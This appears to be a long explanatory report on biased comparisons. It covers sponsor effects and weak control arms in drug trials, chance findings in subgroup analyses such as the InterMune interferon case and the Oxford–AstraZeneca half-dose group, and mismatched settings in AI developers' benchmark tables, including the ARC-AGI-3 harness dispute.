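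But the scores would also miss several other causes. In industry studies, the conclusions agreed with the results less often (a ratio of 0.83), so some of the advantage comes from how authors describe their findings. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, spoke of "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). The review is more cautious, grading the evidence as moderate in quality for efficacy results and low for conclusions.

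Sponsors' drugs could also win more often simply because they are better. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for trial protocols, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a late-stage industry trial. A company will rarely spend that much testing a drug unless earlier results suggest that it will win.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other under different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer funded the trial than when it was tested against the same drugs without that funding. Because the drugs were the same, sponsors' skill in choosing good drugs can't explain the gap. The gap may still reflect a real advantage, however, if a company chose patients or outcomes for which its drug really is better.

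Oostrom's result also limits how much we can blame on comparators. Choosing a weak rival drug cannot explain a gap that remains when trials compare the same drugs, and the trials' observable characteristics did not explain it either. Publication bias, the tendency of unfavourable trials to stay unpublished, was important. Doses could still contribute, but only through differences that the data did not capture. The contradictions among antipsychotic trials may therefore result less from design, and more from unpublished trials, than a reader of Heres and colleagues would suppose.

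### Control arms in cancer trials

Reviewers of cancer trials can compare each control arm with the treatment guidelines of its time. The ASCO Post's *Control Arm Quality in Randomized Oncology Trials Leading to FDA Approval* reports that Hilal and colleagues judged 17% of control arms suboptimal in the randomised trials behind US approvals between 2013 and mid-2018. Most often, the suboptimal arms used a drug that doctors already knew to be inferior or did not allow a combination of drugs.

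Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Use of suboptimal control arms in randomized clinical trials*, examined 453 late-stage trials that Chinese ethics boards had approved from 2016 to 2021. They called a control suboptimal if the guidelines published before the trial's approval did not recommend it, or gave another treatment a higher recommendation. Sixty trials (13.2%) had suboptimal controls, and these trials had enrolled or planned to enrol 18,610 people in China. One tested a drug for HER2-positive breast cancer and gave its control patients chemotherapy plus a placebo, although a 2015 guideline listed drugs that target HER2 as preferred.

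Such percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement. Zhang and colleagues moved 24 doubtful controls out of the suboptimal group because American regulators or guidelines had already accepted them, or because later Chinese guidelines did. Counting them as suboptimal would raise the share from 13.2% to 18.5%. The share also varies by disease. *Design issues with lutetium-177 PSMA-617 registration studies*, a critique of trials in prostate cancer, cites an analysis that found suboptimal controls in a third of randomised trials of urological and genital cancers.

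It is harder to show that these controls changed the results. Of the trials in China with published results, all 12 with a suboptimal control succeeded on their main outcome, compared with 78 of the other 93 (84%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208), but 12 trials are too few to settle the question. If every trial had an 84% chance of success regardless of its control, all 12 would succeed about 12% of the time.

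A control arm can also become weak after its first treatment fails. Suppose a drug already prolongs life as a later treatment, and a new trial gives it to patients from the start. Readers want to know whether the drug works better early than late. If the control patients never get it, the trial instead compares getting the drug early with not getting it at all.

Targeted Oncology's *Postprogression Access to Effective Targeted Therapy Tied to OS Benefit* (2026) reports an analysis of 52 such trials in lung, breast and prostate cancer. On average, only 42% of control patients later received the drug under test or another in its class. In trials of targeted drugs, the survival benefit tended to be smaller where more control patients later received one, with a correlation of about 0.45. The researchers found no such link in immunotherapy trials or across all 52 trials, and describe the result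 as hypothesis-generating. Control patients may go without these drugs for reasons unrelated to the sponsor's design, since some countries in an international trial may not provide them.

### Good reasons for a weak comparator

Sometimes a trial needs a placebo arm to show that it could have detected an effect. Suppose a new antidepressant and an established one each help 50 patients in 100. Both drugs may have worked, or neither may have, since many depressed patients improve on placebo. The FDA guideline calls a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective one "assay sensitivity". Researchers cannot assume a trial has it, because even well-run trials for depression, anxiety and several other conditions often fail to distinguish effective drugs from placebo.

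A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is worse than an old one by more than a fixed margin, and a sponsor can run it without a placebo arm. If the old drug reliably beats placebo by at least 10 points, and the trial rules out a deficit of 5 points or more, the new drug should beat placebo by more than 5. This reasoning fails if the old drug did not have its usual effect in the trial, for example because the dose was too low or patients skipped their pills. Such faults make the arms look alike, which can help a sponsor trying to show non-inferiority, although it hurts one trying to show a difference.

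Placebo trials also need fewer patients. In the earlier example, a new drug helped 60 patients in 100, the existing drug 55 and placebo 40. By a standard calculation, a trial of the new drug would need about 95 patients per arm against placebo, and about 1,500 against the existing drug, to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

E10's solution to the first problem is a three-arm trial of the new drug, an established drug and a placebo. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial can detect an effect. Readers also get a direct comparison between the two drugs. So needing a placebo is not in itself a reason to leave out the established drug. Cost is a better reason, although E10 notes that researchers can make the placebo arm smaller than the others.

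Sponsors cannot easily keep a comparator up to date either, because a better treatment may arrive between a trial's design and its last patient, which can be years apart. *The REFRACT trial* reuses control results from earlier rounds. Its designers considered updating the control treatments as new ones won approval, but decided against it where the new treatment was much more effective, because the older, non-concurrent control results would no longer be comparable. Keeping the old treatment, however, would leave the comparator outdated.

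Improvements in care can also work against a sponsor. *Comparator Event Rates, Baseline Activity, and Operational Selection Pressure*, a study of multiple sclerosis trials, cites evidence that control arms did better than planned in 43% of the late-stage cancer trials that reviewers could evaluate. Sponsors therefore often can't predict how strong their comparator will be, though a control arm that beats the forecast may still be worse than the best available care.

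### What ICH E10 settles

E10's guidance is firmest on the ethics of placebo. Researchers generally should not withhold an existing treatment that prevents death or irreversible harm, except in rare cases, such as when the treatment is so toxic that many patients refuse it. They can still compare a new drug with a placebo by adding each to the standard treatment. For less serious conditions, a placebo is generally acceptable under E10, even if some patients suffer discomfort, as long as patients know about the alternatives and nobody pressures them to take part.

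E10 judges a trial with a weak active comparator by what the sponsor claims. If the sponsor claims only that its drug works, beating an established drug is good evidence even if that drug's dose was too low, as long as the established drug was not harmful. If the sponsor claims that its drug is better, it must have given the established drug to appropriate patients at an appropriate dose and schedule. The imaginary trial of 55 against 45 would therefore be sound evidence that the new drug works, but no evidence that doctors should prefer it.

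This distinction determines what a trial can prove, but E10 doesn't require a sponsor to run the trial that doctors would find most useful. The guideline does not cover each region's legal requirements, and the American version is not binding, even on the FDA. It also does not specify who decides which dose is appropriate, which was the point in dispute in the antipsychotic trials. The comparator should be acceptable in the region where the sponsor will submit the data, but one international trial may serve regions with different standards. Friends of Cancer Research's *Multi Regional Clinical Trials Addressing Standard of Care Variability*, from a working group that included FDA and industry experts, adds that a control should not be inferior to therapies with demonstrated clinical benefit.

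Regulators can also narrow an approval when they doubt a comparator. *Twelve mutations, three trials, and five different labels* describes prostate cancer trials that combined PARP inhibitors, a newer class of drugs, with hormone-blocking drugs. Some control patients who had already taken one hormone-blocking drug received another, which the paper describes as arguably substandard care. The European Medicines Agency was concerned about patients whose cancer had spread to internal organs and who had taken a hormone-blocking drug but not the chemotherapy drug docetaxel. It limited the approval to patients for whom chemotherapy was not clinically indicated.

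## Why do favourable subgroups appear by chance, and how are they reported?

The European Medicines Agency limited the prostate cancer approval on the reasonable idea that a treatment may suit some patients better than others. Researchers look for such differences by analysing subgroups, which are groups of participants such as women or people with mild disease. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, writes that doctors ideally want a trial to show which recognisable patients a treatment helps most, as well as whether it helps on average. But a trial just large enough to show whether a treatment helps on average is usually too small to show which patients it helps most, and results will differ between its subgroups by chance even if the treatment works equally well in all of them.

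### The arithmetic of multiplicity

Suppose a treatment does nothing, and researchers test it at the 5% level in *k* separate groups of patients. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them find nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself *k* times, so

*chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^k*

| Number of independent tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Chance of at least one false benefit |
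|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 50 | 92% | 72% |

This rise is called multiplicity. The last column leaves out false findings of harm, which a sponsor is less likely to advertise.

The formula holds for groups that don't overlap, such as patients from ten countries. If researchers divide the same patients by age, sex and weight, the groups share members and their results are related, so the chance is usually somewhat lower. However, the number of tests grows quickly because researchers can test each subgroup on each outcome, so ten subgroups and three outcomes make 30 tests.

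One simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each p-value would have to be 0.0025 or less, which brings the overall false-positive rate back to about 5%. Readers can apply the correction only if they know how many tests the researchers ran.

### How an effective treatment seems to fail

Chance can also hide a real benefit. The best-known example is ISIS-2, a trial that randomly assigned more than 17,000 patients with a suspected heart attack to a month of daily aspirin or a placebo. Peto reports 804 vascular deaths among 8,587 patients on aspirin (9.4%) and 1,016 among 8,600 on placebo (11.8%) (p < 0.000001).

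The researchers then divided the patients by astrological birth sign. Among those born under Libra or Gemini, 150 died on aspirin and 147 on placebo, so aspirin seemed to have no benefit. Under the other ten signs, 654 died on aspirin and 869 on placebo. Aspirin seemed to help Capricorns most, apparently halving their death rate.

Results like these are to be expected even if aspirin works equally well under every sign. In that case, a standard calculation gives each sign about a 6% chance of showing no benefit at all, and about a 55% chance that at least one of the twelve shows none. Only about a third of the signs would show a significant benefit. Someone who read each sign's result separately would therefore conclude that aspirin was unproven for most people, even though the trial as a whole had proved its benefit beyond reasonable doubt.

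Doctors and regulators have made this mistake with more plausible subgroups. *A Critical Examination of Subgroup Analyses* describes a 1978 trial of aspirin in 585 patients, many of whom had recently had a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply). The trial's subgroup analysis suggested that aspirin did not prevent strokes in women, but only 179 of the patients were women. The FDA approved aspirin to prevent strokes in men only, and did not include women until 1998.

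Peto usually advises applying the overall proportional effect to every subgroup and giving little weight to the subgroup's own result. Patients can still differ in how much they gain. A treatment that prevents a quarter of deaths saves 10 in every 200 patients whose risk of dying is 20%, but only 1 in 200 of those whose risk is 2%. Doctors can work out a patient's gain from the overall effect and the patient's risk, without any subgroup analysis.

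### Significant here, not there

Suppose a drug improves recovery by 10 percentage points in men and 6 points in women, each with a standard error of 4 points. The result is significant for men (p = 0.01) but not for women (p = 0.13). The two results are only 4 points apart, so the drug may well work equally in both, and the difference in significance doesn't show that it works only in men.

An interaction test checks the difference itself. In its simplest form, it divides the gap between the two effects by the standard error of that gap:

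*z = (effect in men − effect in women) / √(standard error in men² + standard error in women²)*

Here *z* is 4 divided by 5.7, or 0.7, and the p-value is 0.48, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Readers could make the same mistake with VIGOR's two aspirin subgroups, since only one showed a significant increase in heart-attack risk.

*Low-Dose Aspirin and the Risk of Stroke and Intracerebral Bleeding* reports such a result well. In this trial of healthy older people, aspirin did not significantly reduce strokes caused by blocked arteries. But among participants aged 85 and over, 14 on aspirin and 24 on placebo had this type of stroke, and the rate on aspirin was 0.51 times the rate on placebo (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.99). On its own, that is a statistically significant benefit. The researchers discounted it because the numbers were small and the interaction test gave a p-value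 of 0.15.

Interaction tests miss many real differences between subgroups, because each subgroup has fewer patients than the whole trial and the test combines the errors of both estimates. If a trial's patients are divided into two equal subgroups, the difference between the two effects has twice the standard error of the overall effect. Detecting a difference as large as the overall effect therefore takes four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect itself.

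Interaction tests also don't protect against subgroups that someone chose after seeing the results. An interaction test comparing Libra and Gemini with the other star signs gives a p-value of about 0.01, based on the ISIS-2 death counts and assuming arms of equal size. That would be strong evidence if someone had named those two signs beforehand. But there are 66 ways to pick two signs out of twelve, and the researchers picked the two with the worst results. *An approach to addressing subpopulation considerations in systematic reviews*, which sets out how reviewers for a US guideline panel judge subgroups, states that no significance test is reliable for interactions found post hoc.

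### Why the best subgroup shrinks on repetition

Suppose a treatment adds 5 points to the recovery rate in each of ten subgroups, and each subgroup's result has a standard error of 5 points. On average, the best subgroup will show a benefit of about 13 points, and the worst will show a harm of about 3. If the researchers repeat the trial in the best subgroup alone, they should expect a benefit of 5 points.

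The other 8 points were due to chance, which had put the subgroup on top; the treatment itself has not become weaker. Statisticians call this shrinkage "regression to the mean". It is strongest in small subgroups, where chance errors are largest. Even if the subgroup does respond better, the difference first measured will usually be larger than the true one.

### What trials report

*High prevalence of potential biases threatens the interpretation of trials* surveyed trials in patients with chronic diseases, of which 43 (27%) reported a subgroup analysis. Only 10 gave an interaction test, while the rest tested each subgroup separately or tested only one subgroup. Seven of the 43 had stated a hypothesis in advance, and none had predicted which subgroup would do better.

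*Subgroup Analysis in Pulmonary Hypertension-Specific Therapy Clinical Trials* found 11 trials of drugs for pulmonary hypertension (high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs) in which researchers claimed a subgroup effect. They supported the claim with an interaction test in three of these trials. Five of the 11 trials missed their primary outcome, four achieved it, and two did not clearly define one. But the researchers presented 9 of their 13 claims only as possible effects.

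In *Evaluation of Evidence of Statistical Support and Corroboration of Subgroup Claims in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Wallach, Sullivan and colleagues (2017) examined 117 subgroup claims from the abstracts of 64 trials. A significant interaction test supported 46 of the claims (39%). Of those 46, the trial researchers had pre-specified 13 and adjusted one for multiple testing. Later studies had tried to corroborate only five of the 46, and none found a significant subgroup effect.

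Five failures are too few to show that nearly all such claims are false, especially since a repeat can be too small to detect a difference. Nobody had published an attempt to confirm the other 41 claims. So most subgroup claims, including the better-supported ones, stay in the literature neither confirmed nor refuted.

### InterMune's interferon trial

The American company InterMune sold interferon gamma-1b (Actimmune) for two rare childhood diseases and hoped to sell it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. An Austrian study of 18 patients had given promising results. InterMune's own trial randomly assigned 330 patients to interferon or placebo (Raghu, Brown and colleagues, 2004).

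*Brief for the United States in Opposition* (Verrilli, Raman and Rao, 2013) gives the fullest account of what happened next. The government filed it against the company's former chief executive, W. Scott Harkonen, so it is one party's account, though it cites the trial record throughout. The clinical trial's primary outcome was survival without worsening lung function. The protocol also listed ten secondary outcomes, with survival seventh, and eight exploratory ones. The trial missed its primary outcome and all the secondary ones.

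Michael Crager, the company's chief statistician, noticed that fewer patients had died on interferon, and suggested a new trial with survival as its primary outcome. He also analysed patients with better lung function separately. Harkonen then had him divide the patients into mild, moderate and severe cases, using boundaries that InterMune chose, and combine the mild and moderate groups.

| Analysis | Interferon | Placebo | p-value |
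|---|---|---|---|
| Survival without worsening, all patients (primary outcome) | – | – | 0.52 |
| Deaths, all patients | 10% | 17% | 0.084 |
| Deaths, better lung function (post hoc) | 3 of 90 | 12 of 92 | 0.024 |
| Deaths, mild and moderate disease combined (post hoc) | 6 of 126 | 21 of 128 | 0.004 |

(The brief describes the 92 patients in the third row as having worse lung function, apparently a slip for the placebo patients in the same subgroup.)

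In August 2002, InterMune announced in a press release that the trial had demonstrated a survival benefit. The subheading read "Reduces Mortality by 70% in Patients with Mild to Moderate Disease". In the text, InterMune admitted that the trial had missed its primary outcome, but it left out the ten missed secondary outcomes and that it had defined the subgroup after seeing the data.

If a drug were useless, the chance of getting a p-value of 0.004 or lower in at least one of three independent tests would be only about 1%. With 13 tests the chance reaches 5%, and the protocol listed 19 outcomes before anyone formed a subgroup. Thomas Fleming, who chaired the trial's outside data monitoring committee, told the jury that to judge a marksman's hit, you need to know how many shots he took.

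An interaction test would not have exposed the problem, because it does not correct for InterMune having placed the subgroup boundary after several looks at the deaths. Subtracting the mild and moderate cases from the totals leaves about 10 deaths among 36 severe patients on interferon and 7 among 40 on placebo. Comparing the two subgroups gives a low interaction p-value, about 0.007. A reader who trusted that result would also have to take seriously the possibility that interferon harmed the severe patients.

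InterMune did fund the trial that could settle the question, which tested survival in patients with mild to moderate disease. *Effect of interferon gamma-1b on survival in patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (King, Albera and colleagues, 2009) reports the results. According to *Management of patients with fibrosing interstitial lung diseases*, 551 patients received interferon and 275 received placebo before the trial stopped early for futility, meaning it was unlikely to show a benefit. By then 15% had died on interferon and 13% on placebo. King and colleagues estimated that the death rate on interferon was 1.15 times the rate on placebo (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.71), which rules out anything near a 70% reduction. They concluded that the result refuted the earlier subgroup findings.

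### The prosecution and the free-speech defence

In 2006, InterMune agreed to pay nearly $37 million to resolve criminal charges and civil liability over its promotion of the drug. The case against Harkonen depended on what he knew and intended. The brief cites testimony that Harkonen said Crager would "cut that data and slice it" until the company got the results it wanted. Harkonen told Crager not to send the FDA every post hoc analysis, because the company didn't want to appear to be searching for a better result. Fleming had warned him about the survival findings, as had the company's chief medical officer and an FDA official. Harkonen did not let anyone with statistical or clinical training review a complete draft of the press release.

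He also had a financial motive. A year's treatment cost about $50,000 per patient, and the press release forecast peak sales of $400 million to $500 million a year. In September 2009, a jury convicted him of wire fraud (fraud using electronic communications) and acquitted him of misbranding the drug.

Harkonen argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the government from punishing him for a scientific conclusion on which reasonable people could disagree. The drug industry's trade association, PhRMA (2013), supported him, arguing that the government may not treat reasonably debatable interpretations of data as wire fraud. A group listed on the Supreme Court's docket (2013) as "Scientists and Academics" also filed a brief.

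The appeals court agreed that a genuine debate is by definition not fraud, but held that the jury had found fraud. Harkonen had called no medical or statistical expert at trial to dispute the government's witnesses. He submitted his most helpful expert statements only at sentencing, and the court refused to overturn the verdict based on evidence the jury had not heard. The government added that those experts, at most, thought a survival benefit could defensibly be inferred from inconclusive data, whereas the press release had presented it as demonstrated.

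Harkonen's supporters were right that a p-value above 0.05 doesn't prove that a drug fails, and that scientists may reasonably find a post hoc result suggestive enough to deserve another trial, as Crager did. But the press release left out the one sentence needed to tell readers that someone had searched for the subgroup, so they couldn't judge how suggestive the result was.

Prosecutors wanted a ten-year prison sentence, according to Fierce Biotech's *Ex-CEO of InterMune sentenced in fraud case*. The judge imposed three years' probation with six months of home confinement, a $20,000 fine and 200 hours of community service, according to the Department of Justice's *Former InterMune CEO Sentenced for False & Misleading Statements*. The government also excluded Harkonen from federal health programmes for five years, and National Law Review noted that he was contesting the exclusion. The Supreme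 Court declined to hear his appeal in December 2013.

President Trump pardoned him on 19 January 2021. The White House (2021) described his offence as fraud based on "a misleading caption in a press release". That description leaves out the post hoc searching and the restricted review, which the courts had treated as evidence of intent.

### The half-dose group in the Oxford–AstraZeneca trials

A subgroup can also arise from a mistake. In 2020 the University of Oxford and the drug company AstraZeneca were testing a COVID-19 vaccine designed as two full doses. The team measured the strength of one batch with a method that overstated it, so some British participants received about half the intended first dose. The researchers told the regulator, which let them keep these people in the trial as a separate group.

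Voysey, Clemens and colleagues published the first results in *Safety and efficacy of the ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine* (2020), and a second article in February 2021 added more cases. Efficacy is the percentage by which the vaccine reduced the rate of symptomatic COVID-19.

| Doses and date of analysis | Cases, vaccine | Cases, control | Efficacy (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half then full, December 2020 | 3 | 30 | 90.0% (67.4 to 97.0) |
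| Two full, December 2020 | 27 | 71 | 62.1% (41.0 to 75.7) |
| Half then full, February 2021 | 10 | 51 | 80.7% (62.1 to 90.2) |
| Two full, February 2021 | 74 | 197 | 63.1% (51.8 to 71.7) |

The interaction test in the first article gave a p-value of 0.010, so chance was not an obvious explanation for the gap between the two efficacy figures. Within each dose group, participants were randomised to vaccine or control, so each figure came from a fair comparison. But participants were not randomised between a half dose and a full one, so the gap between the figures did not come from a fair comparison.

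Nobody in the half-dose group was over 55, while the full-dose group included older people. The half-dose group also waited longer for the second dose. Hardly anyone in it received that dose within eight weeks of the first, whereas most of the Brazilian participants, who all had full doses, received it within six. The February article reported 81.3% efficacy for two full doses at least 12 weeks apart, and 55.1% for two less than six weeks apart. The longer wait could therefore explain much of the half dose's apparent advantage, although the trials had not randomised the interval either.

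Chance probably contributed too. Between the two analyses, the half-dose group had 7 new cases among the vaccinated and 21 among the controls. This suggests an efficacy of roughly 67% in the newer data, close to the figure for two full doses. The estimate rests on only 28 cases and a later period of follow-up, but we would expect this kind of drop from regression to the mean.

AstraZeneca's announcement in November 2020 gave the 90% and 62% figures along with the combined 70%. It didn't mention the age limit, which the head of the American government's vaccine programme disclosed the next day. AstraZeneca said it had run the trials to the highest standards, and one of its executives called the dosing error serendipity. The company was quick to present a favourable difference as a discovery about dosing, though there is no sign here that anyone split the data repeatedly until a subgroup looked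 good.

Britain's regulator authorised two full doses that December. A later trial of more than 32,000 people, mainly in the United States, found 74% efficacy for two full doses four weeks apart. This makes it less likely that a short interval between doses explains all of the low 62% figure, though the trials differed in their participants and countries.

### Criteria for a credible subgroup

Methodologists have turned these lessons into checklists. *Subgroup Analysis of Trials Is Rarely Easy (SATIRE)* lists eleven criteria from 2009, including whether the effect is large, whether it recurs in other studies and whether it appears in related outcomes. ICEMAN, a newer instrument by Schandelmaier and colleagues (2020), has only five core questions for a single trial.

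| ICEMAN's question | InterMune's mild to moderate cases | The half-dose vaccine group |
|---|---|---|
| Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference? | No | No |
| Did earlier evidence support the difference? | Almost none | Almost none |
| Does an interaction test make chance an unlikely explanation? | Only if one ignores the search (p about 0.007) | To some extent (p = 0.010) |
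| Did they test few characteristics, or allow for the number? | No; they analysed repeatedly without adjustment | Unclear; they also examined age and interval |
| If the characteristic is a scale, did they avoid arbitrary cut-points? | No | Does not apply |

The entries for the two cases are judgements, and another assessor might soften some of them. Predicting the direction of a subgroup effect is useful because it halves the number of results that can count as a success, and because someone who has seen the data can't honestly make the prediction. A registry entry can prove when the researchers made the prediction. Pre-specifying a long list of subgroups is much less useful. Peto would take a single pre-specified analysis somewhat more seriously than the rest, but warns that several pre-specified analyses can still give badly wrong answers.

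Checklists set different p-value thresholds for the interaction test. ICEMAN gives its most favourable answer only for p-values of 0.005 or less. *How to report and discuss subgroup analyses in clinical practice guidelines?* counts p-values below 0.05 as a difference and values up to 0.15 as a plausible one. It also requires that the trial showed a meaningful benefit on its primary outcome and that the subgroup characteristic predates randomisation. InterMune's subgroup fails the first of these conditions whatever its p-value. The looser threshold makes some sense because interaction tests often miss real differences, but it will also let through more false ones.

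### A subgroup effect that was confirmed

Panitumumab, a drug for advanced bowel cancer, blocks a receptor on the surface of tumour cells that signals them to grow. The signal passes through a protein called KRAS. In some tumours a mutation leaves KRAS permanently switched on, so blocking the receptor should have no effect. Small earlier studies had also suggested that the drug does not work in these tumours.

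*Wild-Type KRAS Is Required for Panitumumab Efficacy in Patients With Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (Amado et al., 2008) reports tests of stored tumour samples from 427 patients in a completed randomised trial. In patients without a KRAS mutation, the rate of progression or death on panitumumab was 0.45 times the rate with supportive care alone. In the 43% who had a mutation, it was 0.99 times. The p-value for the difference in the drug's effect between the two groups was below 0.0001.

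The researchers had done this analysis after the trial, but they had a mechanism and a predicted direction, and the mutation was either present or absent, so there was no cutoff to adjust. A trial of cetuximab, another drug that blocks the receptor, confirmed the finding the same year. Karapetis and colleagues (2008), in *K-ras Mutations and Benefit from Cetuximab in Advanced Colorectal Cancer*, found that patients without the mutation survived a median of 9.5 months on cetuximab and 4.8 months without it. For patients with the mutation, the figures were 4.5 and 4.6 months. Regulators restricted both drugs to patients whose tumours lack the mutation. This excluded roughly two fifths of the manufacturers' potential customers and spared those patients the side effects of a drug that could not help them.

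## How do developers' benchmark tables compare unlike things?

When an AI developer releases a model, it usually publishes a table with the new model in one column, older and rival models in the others, and a benchmark in each row. The developer chooses which models to compare against and which of the available benchmarks to report, much as a trial sponsor chooses comparators and subgroups.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post that launched the company's flagship model in September 2026, has a table of 40 rows and a long list of footnotes. OpenAI included some rows that Astra loses, such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions on which Astra scored 57.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. The footnotes describe the methods behind many of the scores, which helps show what can differ between two columns.

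### What can differ between two columns

| What can differ | Example from the Astra launch |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four |
| Prompt | On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, OpenAI gave Astra a message resembling one from its own coding product, Codex |
| Time limit | On ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, OpenAI lifted the six-hour limit for its own two models |
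| Reasoning effort | OpenAI reports each model's highest score at any effort setting |
| Safeguards | On ExploitGym, the scores under Claude Fable's name come from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards |
| The test itself | On BenchCAD, the Claude scores reflect three changes to the benchmark, described in Anthropic's system card |
| Who ran the rival | On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and used one of its own models as the grader |

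These differences don't all favour OpenAI. Using Mythos probably helped Anthropic's scores, because a model with fewer safeguards refuses fewer hacking tasks. Astra scored just below Claude Fable 5 on both versions of FrontierCode, even with its extra message. OpenAI says that lifting the time limit made little difference because its models are fast. On SRE-Bench, OpenAI gave Astra and its previous flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, the same number of attempts in each comparison. Astra led by 32 points on one attempt and 31 points on four. Comparing Astra's four attempts with Sol's one would have shown a 43-point lead.

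A developer can copy a rival model's score from a public leaderboard or run the model itself, and either method can make the comparison unequal. A copied score was produced with settings that someone else chose. A developer that runs the rival's model chooses the settings, much as a drug company chooses the dose of a competitor's drug in a trial, and its engineers know their own model far better than the rival's.

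*Why benchmarking is hard*, an opinion piece from Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks, reports how much the harness can affect scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems, switching the harness changed the score by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The harness matters most on tasks like these, where a model takes many steps and the harness determines which tools it has.

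Prompts matter less on simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with one model on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. On so short a test, that range could be due to chance. The programming interface an evaluator uses to reach a model can matter more than prompts or sampling settings. The developer MiniMax reported that its model's score on a customer-service benchmark differed by 23 points depending on the interface.

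A harness can also change over time. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it then retested key models and removed the older results from its default graph. If the older results had stayed, newer models would have seemed better partly because the test conditions had improved, which is the same problem as pooling non-concurrent controls in a clinical trial.

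### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the non-profit foundation behind it, tested Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results on launch day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the developer designed for its own model. Astra's adapter preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations (compaction) so that the model could reuse its earlier work.

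| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
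| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did better at its lowest effort with the adapter than at its highest effort without it. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting, so the improvement did not come from spending more on computing. ARC Prize does not average over runs, so each figure is from a single run. That may partly explain why no reasoning effort beat low effort on the Standard harness.

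In its launch table, OpenAI put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. A footnote disclosed that Astra had run with OpenAI's harness, but not that the other two scores came from ARC Prize's official harness. News outlets then repeated the comparison of 99.9% with 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had published the comparison without the caveat.

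The row shows Astra leading Sol by 92 points. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points, with 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%. The lead with adapters for both models is uncertain. OpenAI had found that the same two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. If they also roughly tripled its score on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses for its official results, Sol would reach about 22% and Astra's lead would be about 77 points. Both comparisons are fairer than the table's and still show a very large improvement.

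OpenAI had already argued against the official harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It explained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to interpret the game from scratch each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest moves. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and sells them that way. It therefore recommends that people comparing models rely on tests with the two settings enabled, which it considers closest to real use.

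ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models through one provider-neutral interface, and believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games that way. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize calls Astra's results a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI.

ARC Prize originally also wanted a neutral harness because people can build a solution into the software. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test in which an older Claude model scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. That objection hardly applies to Astra's adapter, since keeping a model's earlier reasoning is useful in any long task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*,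 ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted this distinction in his July reply to OpenAI, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings that any customer can use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers could be unfair, but thought it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

OpenAI is right that a uniform harness is not automatically fair. Giving every antipsychotic at 20 mg would also be uniform, but 20 mg is a full dose of olanzapine and a small fraction of a dose of ziprasidone. However, OpenAI's argument supports running every model with its own best settings, and it did that for only one column of the launch table. Elsewhere in the same post, OpenAI used a generic harness "for a fair comparison" when it compared how safely several companies' models operate a computer.

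The mismatch may be innocent, since ARC Prize controls the semi-private games and OpenAI may have had no adapter score for Sol to report. OpenAI could still have reported Astra's 62.7% beside the 99.9%.

Other comparisons on this benchmark need the same care. The Decoder's headline compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol played the public games with OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5 played the semi-private games with the official harness. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the foundation tested Opus 5 at only one effort setting because time was short. The finding that Astra needed fewer moves than a typical person on 96% of levels also comes from the adapter runs.

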